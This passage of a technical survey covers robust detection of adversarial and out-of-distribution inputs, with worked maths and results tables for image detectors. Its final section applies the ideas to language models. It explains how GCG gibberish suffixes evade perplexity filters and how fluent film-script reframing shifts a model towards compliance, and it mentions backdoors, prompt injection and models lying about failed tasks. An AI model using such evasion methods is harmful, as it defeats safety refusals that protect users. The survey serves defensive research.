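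The approach did not transfer to photographs. A preliminary version for CIFAR-10 classified only 54% of clean images correctly. *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models* (Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2019) reports 84% accuracy for a flow based on Glow and examines why it wasn't robust.

They begin by proving that even a nearly perfect density model can fail. Here is their construction with some numbers filled in. In 3,072 dimensions, class A lies in a thin shell between radius 1 and radius 1.1, except for one example in a million, which lies inside the ball of radius 1. Class B lies in a shell much further out, except for one example in a billion, which also lies inside the ball. Anything in the ball is therefore a thousand times more likely to be an A than a B. Now take a model that models B exactly but spreads A evenly over everything within radius 1.1. The inner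 ball makes up only 1.1⁻³⁰⁷², or about 10⁻¹²⁷, of that volume, so the model assigns almost no probability to an A there and labels the whole ball B.

The model fits very well by the usual measure, with a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about 0.0003 nats for class A. Yet an attacker can get almost any example of A labelled B by moving it inward by 0.1. The move raises the example's density under the model, so a detector that looks for low densities accepts it. It is unknown whether photographs are arranged in anything like this way. This case shows that a good fit doesn't guarantee security in general, but it doesn't show that every well-fitted model is vulnerable.

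On CIFAR-10, Fetaya and colleagues set a threshold so strict that it rejected 21.4% of genuine test images. They then tried two adaptive attacks, limiting the change to each image to a tiny Euclidean distance of about 0.13. The gradient-based attack succeeded on at most 6% of images, which alone would have made the defence look very strong. The other attack, which used only the system's decisions, succeeded on all of them. On MNIST, where the limit was 1.5, the gradient-based attack succeeded on 14% to 17% of digits and the decision-based attack on none.

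To explain the difference, they blended pairs of images from different classes. The density drops sharply halfway between two MNIST digits, and every blend stayed above the threshold in only 0.5% of pairs. With CIFAR-10 photographs, every blend of all 1,179 pairs stayed above it, and blends were on average slightly more likely than real photographs. An attack that moves gradually through accepted images can therefore get from one class to another on CIFAR-10, but rarely on MNIST.

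The reason seems to be that the label has little effect on the likelihood. A CIFAR-10 image takes more than 10,000 bits to encode under the model, and a difference of about 20 bits between classes is enough for the model to assign 99.999% probability to one label. That difference is far smaller than the normal variation between photographs, so an image scored under the wrong class doesn't get an unusual likelihood. Fetaya and colleagues tested this by pasting MNIST digits onto photographic backgrounds, which added only irrelevant detail and left the task as easy as before. Their model still classified 98% of the digits correctly, but blends were again as likely as real images.

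The generative classifier that Tramèr and colleagues broke was meant to avoid this problem by modelling a network's features instead of pixels. This made it easier to attack, because an ordinary network computes the features, and an attack on that network can make them match those of another class.

### Turning a robust detector into a robust classifier

Tramèr's theorem gives a reason to think that detecting adversarial examples is itself hard, though all these failures might still be the fault of the particular detectors. The theorem shows how to turn a system with a reject option into an ordinary classifier that is just as robust at half the distance.

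Let F be the original system, and let ⊥ again denote rejection. F is robust on an image x with label y if F(x) = y and, for every x′ within ε of x, F(x′) is either y or ⊥. Given a possibly attacked image x̂, the new classifier G returns F's label for x̂ if F accepts it. Otherwise, G returns F's label for any accepted image within ε/2 of x̂, or an arbitrary label if there is none.

Suppose F is robust on x, and an attacker has moved x by at most ε/2 to produce x̂. If F accepts x̂, its label is y, because x̂ is well within ε of x. If F rejects x̂, the search is bound to find something, since x itself lies within ε/2 of x̂ and F accepts it. The search may come across some other accepted image x′ first, but by the triangle inequality

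d(x, x′) ≤ d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε,

and F never gives a wrong label within ε of x. So F(x′) = y, and G is right either way. This holds for every image on which F is robust, so G's robust error at ε/2 is no greater than F's robust error with rejection at ε. G is also at least as accurate as F on clean images.

Suppose ε = 8/255 and a pixel's original value is 100. An attacker with half the budget can raise it to 104. The search then covers values from 100 to 108, which include the original and are all within eight levels of it. The same is true of all the other pixels at once.

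Error-correcting codes work on the same principle. If a sender repeats each bit three times, the receiver can detect up to two flipped bits in a group but correct only one, so it can detect at most twice as many errors as it can correct.

G would take too much computation to use with a real network. On CIFAR-10, where each of an image's 3,072 values can move up to four levels either way, the search covers up to 9³⁰⁷² (about 10²⁹³¹) images, and no known shortcut is sure to find one that the detector accepts. The theorem still matters because G needs no more training data than F. Tramèr argues that data, not computing time, currently limits robust classifiers, so an impressive detector should surprise us about as much as an impressive classifier at half the distance. He acknowledges that this argument has a weak point, since nobody knows whether unlimited computation at classification time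 would help.

The converse is also true. A classifier that is robust at ε/2 can be turned into a detector that rejects x̂ whenever some image within ε/2 of it gets a different label. Suppose this detector accepted an attacked image within ε of x and gave it a wrong label. Then the classifier would give that wrong label to every image within ε/2 of the attacked image, including the point halfway back to x. But that point is also within ε/2 of x, where the classifier is always right, so this can't happen. However, the detector also rejects clean images on which the classifier isn't robust, so its clean accuracy falls to the classifier's robust accuracy.

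### What published claims would imply

Tramèr used the theorem to check the claims for 14 published detectors. Where a paper gave only error rates, he estimated robust accuracy as 100% minus the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the classifier's ordinary error. In 12 of the 14 cases the result was higher than the best classifiers of the time managed at half the distance. Five of the CIFAR-10 results:

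| Detector | Budget | Robust accuracy with rejection, at least | Best classifier at half the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel density plus uncertainty | 2.7 (L2) | 43% | 36% |
| *GAT* | 1.7 (L2) | 90% | 66% |
| Neighbour counts | 4.0 (L2) | 56% | 10% |
| Full method of Lee and colleagues | 20/255 (L∞) | 81% | 59% |
| *The Odds Are Odd* | 8/255 (L∞) | 66% | 79% |

Tramèr describes all twelve as far beyond the state of the art, but the gaps range from two percentage points for one ImageNet detector to 74 for the neighbour-count detector on MNIST. The MNIST claim can't be right, because it covers perturbations larger than the average distance from an MNIST digit to the nearest digit of another class, so an attacker could often replace a 3 with a genuine 8. Raghuram and colleagues had tested their detector adaptively, which again shows how much an adaptive test depends on the quality of the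 attack.

Most of the other papers had used only fixed attacks. Their measurements may be accurate, and the theorem doesn't contradict them. But it does contradict the inference that if a detector catches these attacks, it will catch every attack of the same size. Some of the papers made that inference, and others left it to the reader.

Passing the check does not prove that a detector is secure either. *The Odds Are Odd* was one of the two detectors whose claims looked plausible, yet it detected nothing. The check also becomes easier to pass as classifiers improve. The best CIFAR-10 classifier in Bunzel's comparison now reaches 75.28% robust accuracy at 8/255, so a claim of about 75% at 16/255 with rejection would now pass, although it would have failed in 2021.

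Certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee, offer a separate test of the factor of two. One certified CIFAR-10 classifier reached 39% at 4/255 and 33% at 8/255, while a certified detector reached 37% at 8/255 and 32% at 16/255. Tramèr points out that the theorem means less for certified systems, because unlimited computing clearly would help to certify them. The detector's results still closely match the classifier's at half the distance, as one would expect if detection doubles the distance and does nothing else.

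### Randomness, secrets and limited access

A defender might object that real attackers seldom know everything, and could make the detector random so that its behavior is harder to predict. The theorem also covers random systems, so the limit still applies, but randomness can make successful attacks harder to find. Carlini and Wagner thought it the most promising approach they tested. On CIFAR-10, the uncertainty detector, which switches off random units, forced them to use perturbations about five times as long. Even so, 98% of their attacks succeeded, and the changes remained invisible.

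Randomness can also help the attacker. The generative classifier that Tramèr and colleagues examined was so variable that it misclassified a clean image 5% to 10% of the time, so an attacker who kept submitting the same unaltered image would eventually get a wrong answer.

A defender can also keep part of the detector secret, such as which activations DAAIN samples. How much this helps depends on how easily an attacker can build a substitute. Carlini and Wagner gave the attacker only 5% of the MNIST training data, and that was enough to imitate the kernel density detector and evade the real one with no increase in distortion. Kaya and colleagues found more benefit in hiding the network as well. When they prepared adversarial images on one CIFAR-10 network and used them on another of the same design, the share that fooled the classifier fell from 97% to 46%. A test on batches of 100 images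 at the best layer detected them 84% of the time instead of 3%. A secret key that the defender could change after a leak would be better than a secret design, though none of these experiments tests one.

Limiting queries makes sense against attackers who learn by trial and error. The decision-based attack that defeated the flow of Fetaya and colleagues needs only the system's answers, so an operator could restrict how many answers each user gets or investigate users whose images are often rejected. Query limits would not help against an attack prepared on a substitute network, which may need only one query. These measures make attacks harder, and for many systems that may be enough. Researchers who report results that depend on them should state what they assume the attacker does not know.

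### Beyond the distance bound

The theorem also covers only familiar images that an attacker has changed by a limited distance, and it requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality. The usual measure of a patch, the number of adjacent pixels it covers, violates that inequality. Two small patches in opposite corners of an image are each a small change, but together they don't form a small patch, so two changes of size ε/2 can combine into one larger than ε. Whether a similar result holds for patches is an open question.

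Detectors may even have a practical advantage over classifiers within the distance bound. For certain artificial problems, under standard cryptographic assumptions, learning a robust classifier takes an infeasible amount of computing. The theorem doesn't extend this result to detectors, because the classifier it yields is itself infeasible to run. An efficient detector could therefore exist in principle where an efficient classifier doesn't. Nobody has shown that photographs are such a case, and Tramèr doubts it because human vision seems to classify robustly and efficiently.

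The theorem does not cover images from new classes. A house number is far from every CIFAR-10 photograph and has no correct label to recover, so rejecting it is the only right answer. A detector could be excellent at this and useless against small perturbations, or the reverse. An attacker can also disguise a house number, as Kaya and colleagues did successfully, but a defender facing that threat can train on examples of what the detector should reject, an option this section has mostly not discussed.

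## Detectors trained on outliers or attacks

A defender who expects disguised foreign images can collect some foreign images, disguise them, and train a detector to reject them. This gives up the main advantage of a detector trained only on normal images, so it should improve detection, preferably of images and perturbations that were not in the training. Below, "outlier" means a foreign image used in training, and "foreign image" means one used in testing.

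### Outlier exposure

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich introduced outlier exposure in 2018. It adds a second term to a classifier's training loss, which Li and colleagues write as

L = average of CE(f(x), y) over normal images + α · average of CE(f(x′), u) over outliers.

CE is the cross-entropy (the usual loss for classifiers), u is the uniform distribution over the classes, and α sets the weight of the outliers. The first term trains the network to predict the right label, and the second trains it to spread its probability evenly when the image is an outlier. With ten classes, the cross-entropy with u is log 10, or 2.30, for a perfectly even output and 4.15 for an output that puts 91% on one class and 1% on each of the others. After training, the detector flags any image for which the network's highest probability is low.

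Li and colleagues compared two networks trained on CIFAR-10, one with outlier exposure and one without. Outlier exposure improved detection on most datasets of new classes but not on MNIST, probably because handwritten digits look so little like the natural images in the other benchmarks. It also cut the classifier's accuracy by over 10% on images that had changed in style or quality but still belonged to the original classes. The network had learned to make low-confidence predictions on a wide range of images, which apparently included some of the shifted photographs of cats and trucks.

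Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images also fell, but the evidence for this drop is mixed. In their 2020 paper on attacks against detectors, Chen and colleagues measured 94.6% accuracy with outlier exposure and 94.1% without it. They used a different network and took their outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small pictures from the web. They did not test shifted images, so their result does not contradict the larger loss on those images.

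### A class for everything else

A more direct approach is to give the classifier an extra class for foreign images and train it to put outliers there. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as the outliers, and then tested it on the other classes of CIFAR-100. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class, since they resemble cups, but often failed to put hamsters and mice there, since they are closer to porcupines.

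The training set was tiny and the test was harsh, because two outlier classes can hardly represent every possible outlier. A large outlier collection covers much more. But the experiment shows that a model trained with the extra class learns the difference between porcupines and skyscrapers, not a general concept of the unfamiliar.

### Attacking the outliers during training

Outlier exposure gives almost no protection against an attacker who targets the detector. ALOE, the method that Chen and colleagues proposed in the same 2020 paper, therefore attacks the training images. It minimises

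average over normal images of max_δ [−log F(x + δ)_y] + λ · average over outliers of max_δ CE(F(x′ + δ), u),

where F(x)_y is the probability of the correct label and both maxima cover perturbations within the budget. For every normal image, PGD looks for the perturbation that most reduces the probability of the right label. For every outlier, it looks for the one that makes the output least even. The network then trains on the results.

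Chen and colleagues also trained versions without some of these parts, which shows what each part contributes. The table gives AUROCs on CIFAR-10, averaged over six collections of foreign images. In the attacked test, the attacker could change each pixel value in both normal and foreign images by up to one level out of 255.

| Training | Clean | Attacked |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.6% | 10.3% |
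| Ordinary, plus clean outliers (outlier exposure) | 98.5% | 25.1% |
| Attacked normal images, no outliers | 87.2% | 66.7% |
| Attacked normal images, clean outliers | 97.8% | 78.4% |
| Attacked normal images, attacked outliers (ALOE) | 98.3% | 91.3% |

Most of the robustness comes from ordinary adversarial training, which attacks the normal images and needs no outliers. Training on clean outliers as well adds about 12 points, and attacking those outliers adds another 13. ALOE did worse on harder problems, with an AUROC of 61.2% on CIFAR-100 at the same attack budget and 75.5% on CIFAR-10 when the budget rose to 4/255.

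ALOE detected few ordinary adversarial examples. When Chen and colleagues used PGD to attack a CIFAR-10 classifier with a perturbation size of 1/255, ALOE flagged 8.9% of the attacked images at a threshold that flags 5% of clean ones. No other detector in the test flagged more than 13%. ALOE's classifier was 84.0% accurate on attacked images, compared with 25.4% for an ordinary network. Adversarial training without outliers gave 84.8%, so adding outliers did not improve robustness to this attack.

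### Choosing harder outliers

Most pictures in a large web collection are easy to tell from CIFAR-10, and a detector learns little from seeing more of them. In *ATOM*, a second paper by the same team, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) therefore select outliers that the current detector has trouble telling from normal images. Before each pass through the training data, they draw 400,000 random outliers and rank them from most to least normal-looking. They skip the first 50,000 for CIFAR-10, or the first 200,000 for CIFAR-100, and train on the next 100,000. They chose how many to skip using separate validation images. They may skip the top-ranked images partly because Tiny Images still contains pictures of CIFAR-10 classes after the usual filtering, so some of those images are not outliers.

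The selected images go into an extra class, and PGD attacks half of them in each batch. The normal images stay clean.

ATOM was also tested on image corruptions, which were not part of its training. Chen and colleagues applied 15 types of corruption, such as noise and blur, to each foreign image at five strengths, and kept whichever of the 75 versions the detector scored as most normal. The next table shows the share of foreign images that the detector accepted when its threshold was set to accept 95% of normal ones.

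| Foreign images | Outlier exposure, CIFAR-10 | ATOM, CIFAR-10 | ATOM, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 3.7% | 1.7% | 32.3% |
| Worst of 75 corruptions | 56.3% | 25.3% | 93.2% |
| Attacked with PGD | 99.9% | 20.6% | 38.7% |
| Corrupted and attacked | 100.0% | 38.9% | 93.4% |

Chen and colleagues describe the CIFAR-10 result on corruptions as surprisingly good generalisation to unseen attacks. It did not carry over to CIFAR-100, where ATOM withstood PGD fairly well but failed to flag 93% of corrupted out-of-distribution images.

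ATOM's ablation also suggests that its performance on corrupted images came mostly from choosing better outliers and owed little to training on attacks. A version trained on the same selection of outliers but without attacks did about as well as ATOM on unaltered and corrupted images, but it let through about 99.9% of those attacked with PGD. Training on PGD attacks thus protected against PGD attacks. Outlier searches by Yoon and colleagues exposed a similar gap in ATOM.

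### Proving a bound on confidence

PGD finds a bad perturbation but not necessarily the worst one, so a detector that withstands PGD may still fail against a stronger attack. In *Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data*, Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein (2020) prove an upper bound on the classifier's confidence for all perturbations of an out-of-distribution image within the allowed budget. Their method, GOOD, trains the classifier to keep this bound low.

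The proof uses interval bound propagation. Each pixel value x is replaced by the interval from x − ε to x + ε, and every layer computes new intervals from the ones it receives. Suppose a unit computes 2a − 3b, with a between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3. Its upper bound is 2 × 0.6 − 3 × 0.1 = 0.9 and its lower bound is 2 × 0.4 − 3 × 0.3 = −0.1. If the network then replaces negative values with zero, the interval becomes 0 to 0.9. These bounds are always valid but often loose, because a and b may depend on the same pixels in ways that keep them from reaching those extremes together.

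At the last layer, the calculation gives an upper bound u_kl on how far the output for class k can exceed the output for class l. The confidence then satisfies

confidence ≤ max over k of 1 / Σ_l exp(−u_kl).

If none of the ten class outputs can exceed another by more than 1, the confidence can't be higher than 1 / (1 + 9e⁻¹), or about 23%. GOOD guaranteed a confidence below 22.7% for one photograph of a chimpanzee, which belongs to none of the CIFAR-10 classes, under every perturbation that changes each pixel value by up to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

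Bitterwolf and colleagues also trained on Tiny Images, which contains pictures of CIFAR-10 classes. Forcing low confidence around a picture of a dog labelled as an outlier also lowers confidence on the dogs in CIFAR-10. One version of GOOD therefore applies the bound to only the easiest 80% of outliers in each batch and treats the rest as clean outliers. The next table shows AUROCs for CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 as the out-of-distribution images. The attacker could change only the CIFAR-100 images, by up to 0.01.

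| Training | Clean | Strongest attack found | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlier exposure | 92.4% | 11.0% | 0% |
| ACET (attacked outliers) | 90.7% | 74.5% | 0% |
| GOOD, bound on 80% of outliers | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| GOOD, bound on all outliers | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

ACET, an earlier method that trains on attacked outliers, did much better than GOOD against real attacks but has no guarantee. Stronger attacks could lower its 74.5%, whereas no attack within the budget can push the last version of GOOD below 54.2%. Bitterwolf and colleagues warn that some of the measured figures may be too high despite their serious effort to find strong attacks, because every unit in a layer can output zero around an out-of-distribution image, which leaves PGD with no gradient to follow. They exposed some of the weaknesses only by using perturbations prepared on other networks.

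A guaranteed AUROC of 54.2% is barely better than chance, and the version with the better clean score has a guaranteed AUROC below chance. The method does much better when the normal classes are less similar to the foreign images. With house numbers as the normal data and a budget of 0.03, the guaranteed AUROC was at least 97% on all four foreign collections in the main test, none of which GOOD had trained on. With MNIST digits as the normal data and a budget of 0.3, GOOD had not trained on letters but separated unaltered letters from digits with an AUROC of 99.0%. Its guaranteed AUROC for letters was only 3.3%.

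The guarantees barely reduce accuracy. The 80% version classified 90.1% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, the same as an ordinary network, while a classifier certified with the same interval method at 2/255 got 71.2% right. This is consistent with Tramèr's theorem, which concerns perturbed normal images. GOOD's guarantees don't cover those, so an attacker could still get a real stop sign flagged as out-of-distribution. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) later combined GOOD's guarantees with those of a method whose confidence provably falls as images move away from the training data. It reports almost no loss in accuracy or in detection of unperturbed outliers.

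### Stronger tests

Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022) objected in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* that earlier defences had passed easy tests. Some were tested only against tiny perturbations, such as 1/255. Others were tested against attacks on out-of-distribution images but not in-distribution ones, or on the classifier but not the detector.

The last mistake, attacking the classifier instead of the detector, makes a large difference. OSAD, a defence that uses no outliers, had an AUROC of 81.3% under attacks on its classifier and 54.4% under attacks on its detector.

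Azizmalayeri and colleagues ran PGD directly on each detector's score, with a budget of 8/255. The table shows some of their AUROCs with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution dataset, averaged over eight out-of-distribution datasets. HAT is a variant of adversarial training for classifiers and uses no outliers.

| Detector | Clean | Normal images attacked | Foreign images attacked | Both attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
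| Mahalanobis distance, ordinary vision transformer | 99.5% | 13.6% | 49.5% | 0.0% |
| ATOM | 98.3% | 15.6% | 44.7% | 6.7% |
| ALOE, using confidence | 84.3% | 66.4% | 53.8% | 28.7% |
| HAT, using Mahalanobis distance | 78.9% | 57.2% | 58.6% | 36.9% |
| ATD | 94.3% | 83.7% | 86.2% | 69.3% |

An attack that changes both normal and foreign images can push their scores towards each other, and almost every earlier method did worse than random guessing against it. ATOM was especially vulnerable because it had never trained on attacked normal images. The best earlier defence was HAT combined with another scoring method, at 41.5%, even though HAT never trains on foreign images.

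The comparison may slightly understate ALOE's performance. Its clean AUROC here is 84.3%, against 98.3% in its own paper, so the retrained version was weaker even without an attack. Azizmalayeri and colleagues trained all the defences at 8/255, and training against larger perturbations usually lowers clean performance. Still, 28.7% is so low that even a large improvement would leave ALOE a weak detector.

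The paper's own method, ATD, takes features from a network already trained with HAT and passes them to a discriminator, a second network that separates normal from foreign inputs. A generator is trained to produce features that the discriminator mistakes for normal ones. These serve as new outliers throughout training, alongside real outliers, which are photographs of food. During training, PGD is used to attack the normal images and the food photographs but not the generated features, because attacking those made the result worse.

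Most of ATD's robustness comes from its features. When both in-distribution and out-of-distribution inputs were attacked, its AUROC was 2.9% with features from an ordinary network. With HAT features, it was 51.1% when the discriminator trained on clean images and 69.3% when it trained on attacked ones. Kaya and colleagues, who used no outliers, also found that an adversarially trained classifier made a detector harder to evade.

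### Outliers made to order

Suitable outliers are harder to find for a detector of, say, abnormal brain scans than for one that works on photographs, where ATD could use pictures of food. In *RODEO*, Mirzaei, Jafari and colleagues (2025) argue that outliers should be both close to the normal data and varied, and they illustrate this with Gaussians.

Suppose the normal data are centred at 0 and the foreign data 4 units away, both with a standard deviation of 1, and an attacker can move any point by 0.5. If the training outliers are also centred 4 units away in the same direction, the best boundary is halfway, at 2. The attacker can then get 6.7% of foreign points accepted and 6.7% of normal points rejected. If the outliers are 8 units away, the boundary moves to 4 and 69% of foreign points are accepted. If the outliers lie in the opposite direction, nearly all foreign points are accepted.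 Outliers on every side would give a boundary that surrounds the normal data and works in any direction, although the proof assumes the designer knows how far away the foreign data will be.

RODEO builds such outliers from the names of the normal classes. It finds words with related meanings, such as "nail" for "screw", and adds descriptions of defects, such as "broken screw". Then it adds a lot of noise to a normal image and uses a diffusion model to remove the noise while guiding the image towards one of the new descriptions. It discards images that still match the original class too closely and uses the rest as an extra class in adversarial training.

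The detectors in the next table use the same method and differ only in their source of outliers. One class is treated as normal and the others as anomalous. Each cell gives the AUROC on clean images, followed by the AUROC after 1,000 steps of PGD against the detector, with a budget of 8/255 for the small images and 2/255 for the scans.

| Outliers | CIFAR-10 | MNIST | Head CT scans |
|---|---|---|---|
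| Random noise | 64.4% / 15.2% | 60.1% / 11.6% | 59.0% / 0.5% |
| ImageNet photographs | 87.3% / 69.3% | 90.0% / 42.8% | 61.8% / 1.3% |
| RODEO | 87.4% / 70.2% | 99.4% / 94.6% | 87.3% / 68.6% |

On CIFAR-10, RODEO's outliers improve the result by less than one point over ordinary ImageNet photographs, which were already close to the normal data. The gain is much larger on digits and scans. RODEO's advantage over ATD also varies by dataset. In a separate comparison on standard out-of-distribution datasets, RODEO scores 69.5% against ATD's 69.1% for CIFAR-10, and 64.7% against 54.8% for CIFAR-100.

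The foreign classes may not be entirely new to RODEO. A search for words related to "cat" could easily return "dog", and dogs are among the foreign images when cats are the normal class. ImageNet also contains many dogs. This may be sensible engineering, but it means the CIFAR-10 score measures how well RODEO detects classes that its designer could name in advance.

The tests also used the kind of perturbation RODEO was trained on. It scored almost the same against AutoAttack as against PGD, which suggests that PGD had not simply failed to find good perturbations. But both attacks change pixel values within the limit used in training, so these results don't show whether RODEO would withstand a patch or a rotation.

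### Smoothing without training

Adversarial training takes a lot of compute, and some operators can't retrain the model they use. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) presents ROSS, a detector that needs no training and is therefore a useful baseline for measuring how much training helps.

ROSS makes 25 copies of an input, adds random Gaussian noise to each, and scores them all with an existing detector. It takes the median m of the 25 scores, which a few extreme values can't move far, and the median absolute deviation d, the typical distance of a score from m. High scores mean familiar here, the reverse of the convention used so far. The final score is

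ROSS = min(t, m) + max(0, m − t) · (1 + λ/d),

where t is the value that 95% of normal inputs exceed and λ = 0.05. An input with m below t keeps its median as its score. Above t, it gets a bonus that is larger when the copies agree. If t = 0.5 and m = 0.7, the score is 0.90 when d is 0.05 and 0.75 when d is 0.2. The idea is that scores vary more around foreign inputs than around normal ones. The bonus applies only above t because some very foreign inputs have scores that are low but steady.

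On CIFAR-10, with out-of-distribution images perturbed by up to 8/255 to look in-distribution, ROSS raised the AUROC of maximum softmax probability, the classifier's confidence, from 3.76% to 52.65%. The best variant, which used distance to the decision boundary, reached 58.81%. These are big improvements on a detector whose rankings the attack had nearly reversed, but the results are only slightly above the 50% of random guessing. On CIFAR-100, the best result was 44.72%, below that level.

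With perturbations of 2/255, the best variant still scored 81% on CIFAR-10, so ROSS is useful against small perturbations. Running the copies in parallel keeps it fast, at 11.4 milliseconds per image compared with 9.6 for plain confidence.

The choice of how much noise to use involves a trade-off. The following AUROCs are for a version of ROSS built on GEN, a score similar to entropy, when the out-of-distribution images are attacked.

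| Standard deviation of the noise | Clean | 2/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2% | 77.7% | 18.9% |
| 0.1 (the default) | 84.7% | 78.8% | 54.3% |
| 0.25 | 58.8% | 57.7% | 50.5% |

With the most noise, the attack hardly matters, because the detector has little left to lose.

In ROSS's main tests, the attack changes one side at a time, as in two of the columns for ATD. At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, ROSS's best variant scored about 59% whichever side was attacked, while ATD scored 84% and 86%. The two tests used different networks and foreign images, so the gap of about 25 points is only a rough estimate of what training on outliers and attacks adds. ROSS, with an ordinary network, did about as well as Mahalanobis distance did with HAT, an adversarially trained network, which scored 57% and 59%.

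That assumes ROSS's figures are reliable. The main attacks used to test it followed the gradient of the underlying score and did not account for the noise, the median or the bonus, so they were not fully adaptive. Stoica and colleagues also tried an adaptive attack that averages gradients over random noise, but only with five copies and a budget of 4/255. It was weaker than the standard attack, leaving the AUROC about three points higher.

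They attribute this to the low noise level, at which averaging gains little and makes the gradients less precise. That may be right. But an attacker who knows the defence can always use the simpler attack, so an adaptive attack that does worse has not exposed any further weakness in the defence. The result doesn't show how well a better-designed attack would do at 8/255.

### Training meant to reach unseen attacks

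Several methods aim from the outset at perturbations outside their training. Confidence-calibrated adversarial training, or CCAT, which Stutz, Hein and Schiele published in 2020, teaches the network to become less confident as a perturbation grows. The target for an attacked image is a mixture,

λ · (true label) + (1 − λ) · (uniform distribution), with λ = (1 − ‖δ‖/ε)¹⁰.

The hope is that the network will also keep its confidence low on perturbations larger than the budget, which ordinary adversarial training does not cover. A confidence threshold then rejects the attacked images.

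CCAT trains only on L∞ perturbations, but Stutz and colleagues found that it also improved robustness to L∞ perturbations larger than those used in training, perturbations in other norms, and attacks that alter only a frame around the picture. Their test was adaptive because the attacks maximised confidence in a wrong label, as an attacker would to pass the confidence threshold.

The formula also helps explain why CCAT rejected digits with almost invisible changes, a weakness that Chen, Raghuram and colleagues found in 2023. With ten classes, the target confidence falls to 64% when a perturbation uses a twentieth of the budget, and the target distribution is practically uniform at half the budget. CCAT extends its protection to new attacks partly by rejecting images that it could have classified.

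*Detecting Adversarial Data via Perturbation Forgery* (2024) trains a binary detector on forged attacks. It varies the statistics of known adversarial noise and applies the resulting noise to parts of normal images. If the forged noise covers the range that real attacks produce, the detector should recognise attacks that were not in its training data. The held-out attacks include images altered by generative models and physical attacks such as patches, so the test is much broader than one that only holds out a second L∞ attack.

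EPS-AD (2023) uses a diffusion model trained on natural images to estimate the direction in which an image would become more probable. It adds different amounts of noise to the input, averages the estimates, and measures how far the average lies from those of natural images. The diffusion model needs no attack examples, so designers can use them only when setting up the comparison.

Perturbation Forgery and EPS-AD both address attacks that the detector was not trained on, but such attacks are not necessarily aimed at the detector. An adaptive attacker would add the detector's score to the attack objective, as Carlini and Wagner did. For EPS-AD, this requires computing gradients through many runs of a diffusion model, which is slow but gives little protection against an attacker who needs only one image.

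## Density and distance detectors on language models

Almost every attack covered so far alters an image within a perturbation budget. Attacks on chatbots use text and have no such limit, so an attack may be a whole page of new writing. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to answer a harmful request it would normally refuse. A prompt injection hides instructions in material the model processes, such as an email. A backdoor is a behaviour that someone trained into a model and that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. Models also misbehave without an attacker, such as by lying to a user about a failed task, and a detector fitted to normal conversations might catch that too.

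### Perplexity and gibberish suffixes

A language model predicts each token (a word or part of a word) from the tokens before it, much as PixelCNN does with pixels. The usual score for a text of n tokens is its perplexity:

PPL(x) = exp( −(1/n) · Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁) ).

A perplexity filter rejects any prompt whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. Suppose a model gives the four tokens of a short request probabilities of 0.5, 0.25, 0.2 and 0.4. Their product is 0.01, so the perplexity is 0.01 to the power −1/4, or about 3.2. This means the model's average uncertainty per token was the same as in a choice among about three equally likely tokens.

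Such filters suited the automated jailbreaks of 2023. The best known, GCG, appends a suffix that a search procedure builds token by token and that usually reads as gibberish. If four tokens with a probability of 0.0001 each follow the request in the example, the perplexity of the whole prompt rises from 3.2 to 178. Alon and Kamfonas (2023), in *Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity*, used GPT-2 to score prompts with such suffixes and found exceedingly high perplexity. But many kinds of ordinary prompt also had high perplexity, so a plain threshold raised too many false alarms. They fixed this by training a small classifier on perplexity and prompt length, which still caught most of the attacks. The classifier was not a normal-only detector, because it learned from examples of the attack.

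Averaging over the whole prompt can also hide a suffix. If the same four gibberish tokens follow 96 ordinary ones, the perplexity is only 4.4, although the last four tokens alone have a perplexity of 10,000. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, therefore also scored prompts in short windows. They found that the search procedures of the time had trouble producing suffixes that both worked and read naturally enough to pass, so the filter's success depended on a weakness of this one kind of attack.

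### Fluent jailbreaks

In *Hiding in Plain Text*, Farzam, Behabahani and colleagues (2026) study attacks that keep a harmful goal but change its framing, such as by presenting it as a scene in a film script. These prompts are fluent and plausible in context, so their perplexity is about the same as that of any other request for a story.

Farzam and colleagues explain why reframing works with a simple model of the decision to comply. Let v list the net value of a task on several considerations, and let w(F) be the weights that the framing F puts on them. The language model complies if

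w(F) · v > U,

where U is a learned threshold. Suppose a task has a value of 2 for usefulness and −5 for harm, and U is 0. With equal weights of 0.5, the total is −1.5 and the model refuses. A framing that shifts the weights to 0.9 and 0.1 raises the total to 1.3, and the model complies with the same task. The formula comes from research on how framing affects people's attitudes, so for language models it is closer to an analogy than to a description of what they compute.

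FrameShield, a detector by Farzam and colleagues, detects unusual framing in a model's activations. A separate module first splits the activations into one part that represents the prompt's goal and another that represents its framing. The module is trained on pairs of prompts that share a goal but differ in framing, or the reverse. The researchers built these pairs from established jailbreak and safety datasets, so FrameShield relies on known attacks even though its last step is anomaly detection.

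### Traces in the activations

A prompt that passes as ordinary text may still look unusual inside the model. Liang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models*, built a detector called LoD for models that accept both images and text. At each layer ℓ, a linear classifier uses the activations e_ℓ to estimate the probability that the input is unsafe:

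C_ℓ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w_ℓ · e_ℓ − b_ℓ)).

Liang and colleagues trained these classifiers on 100 pairs, each with one harmless question and one openly harmful one. None of the questions was a jailbreak. The classifiers passed 90% accuracy as early as the fourth layer.

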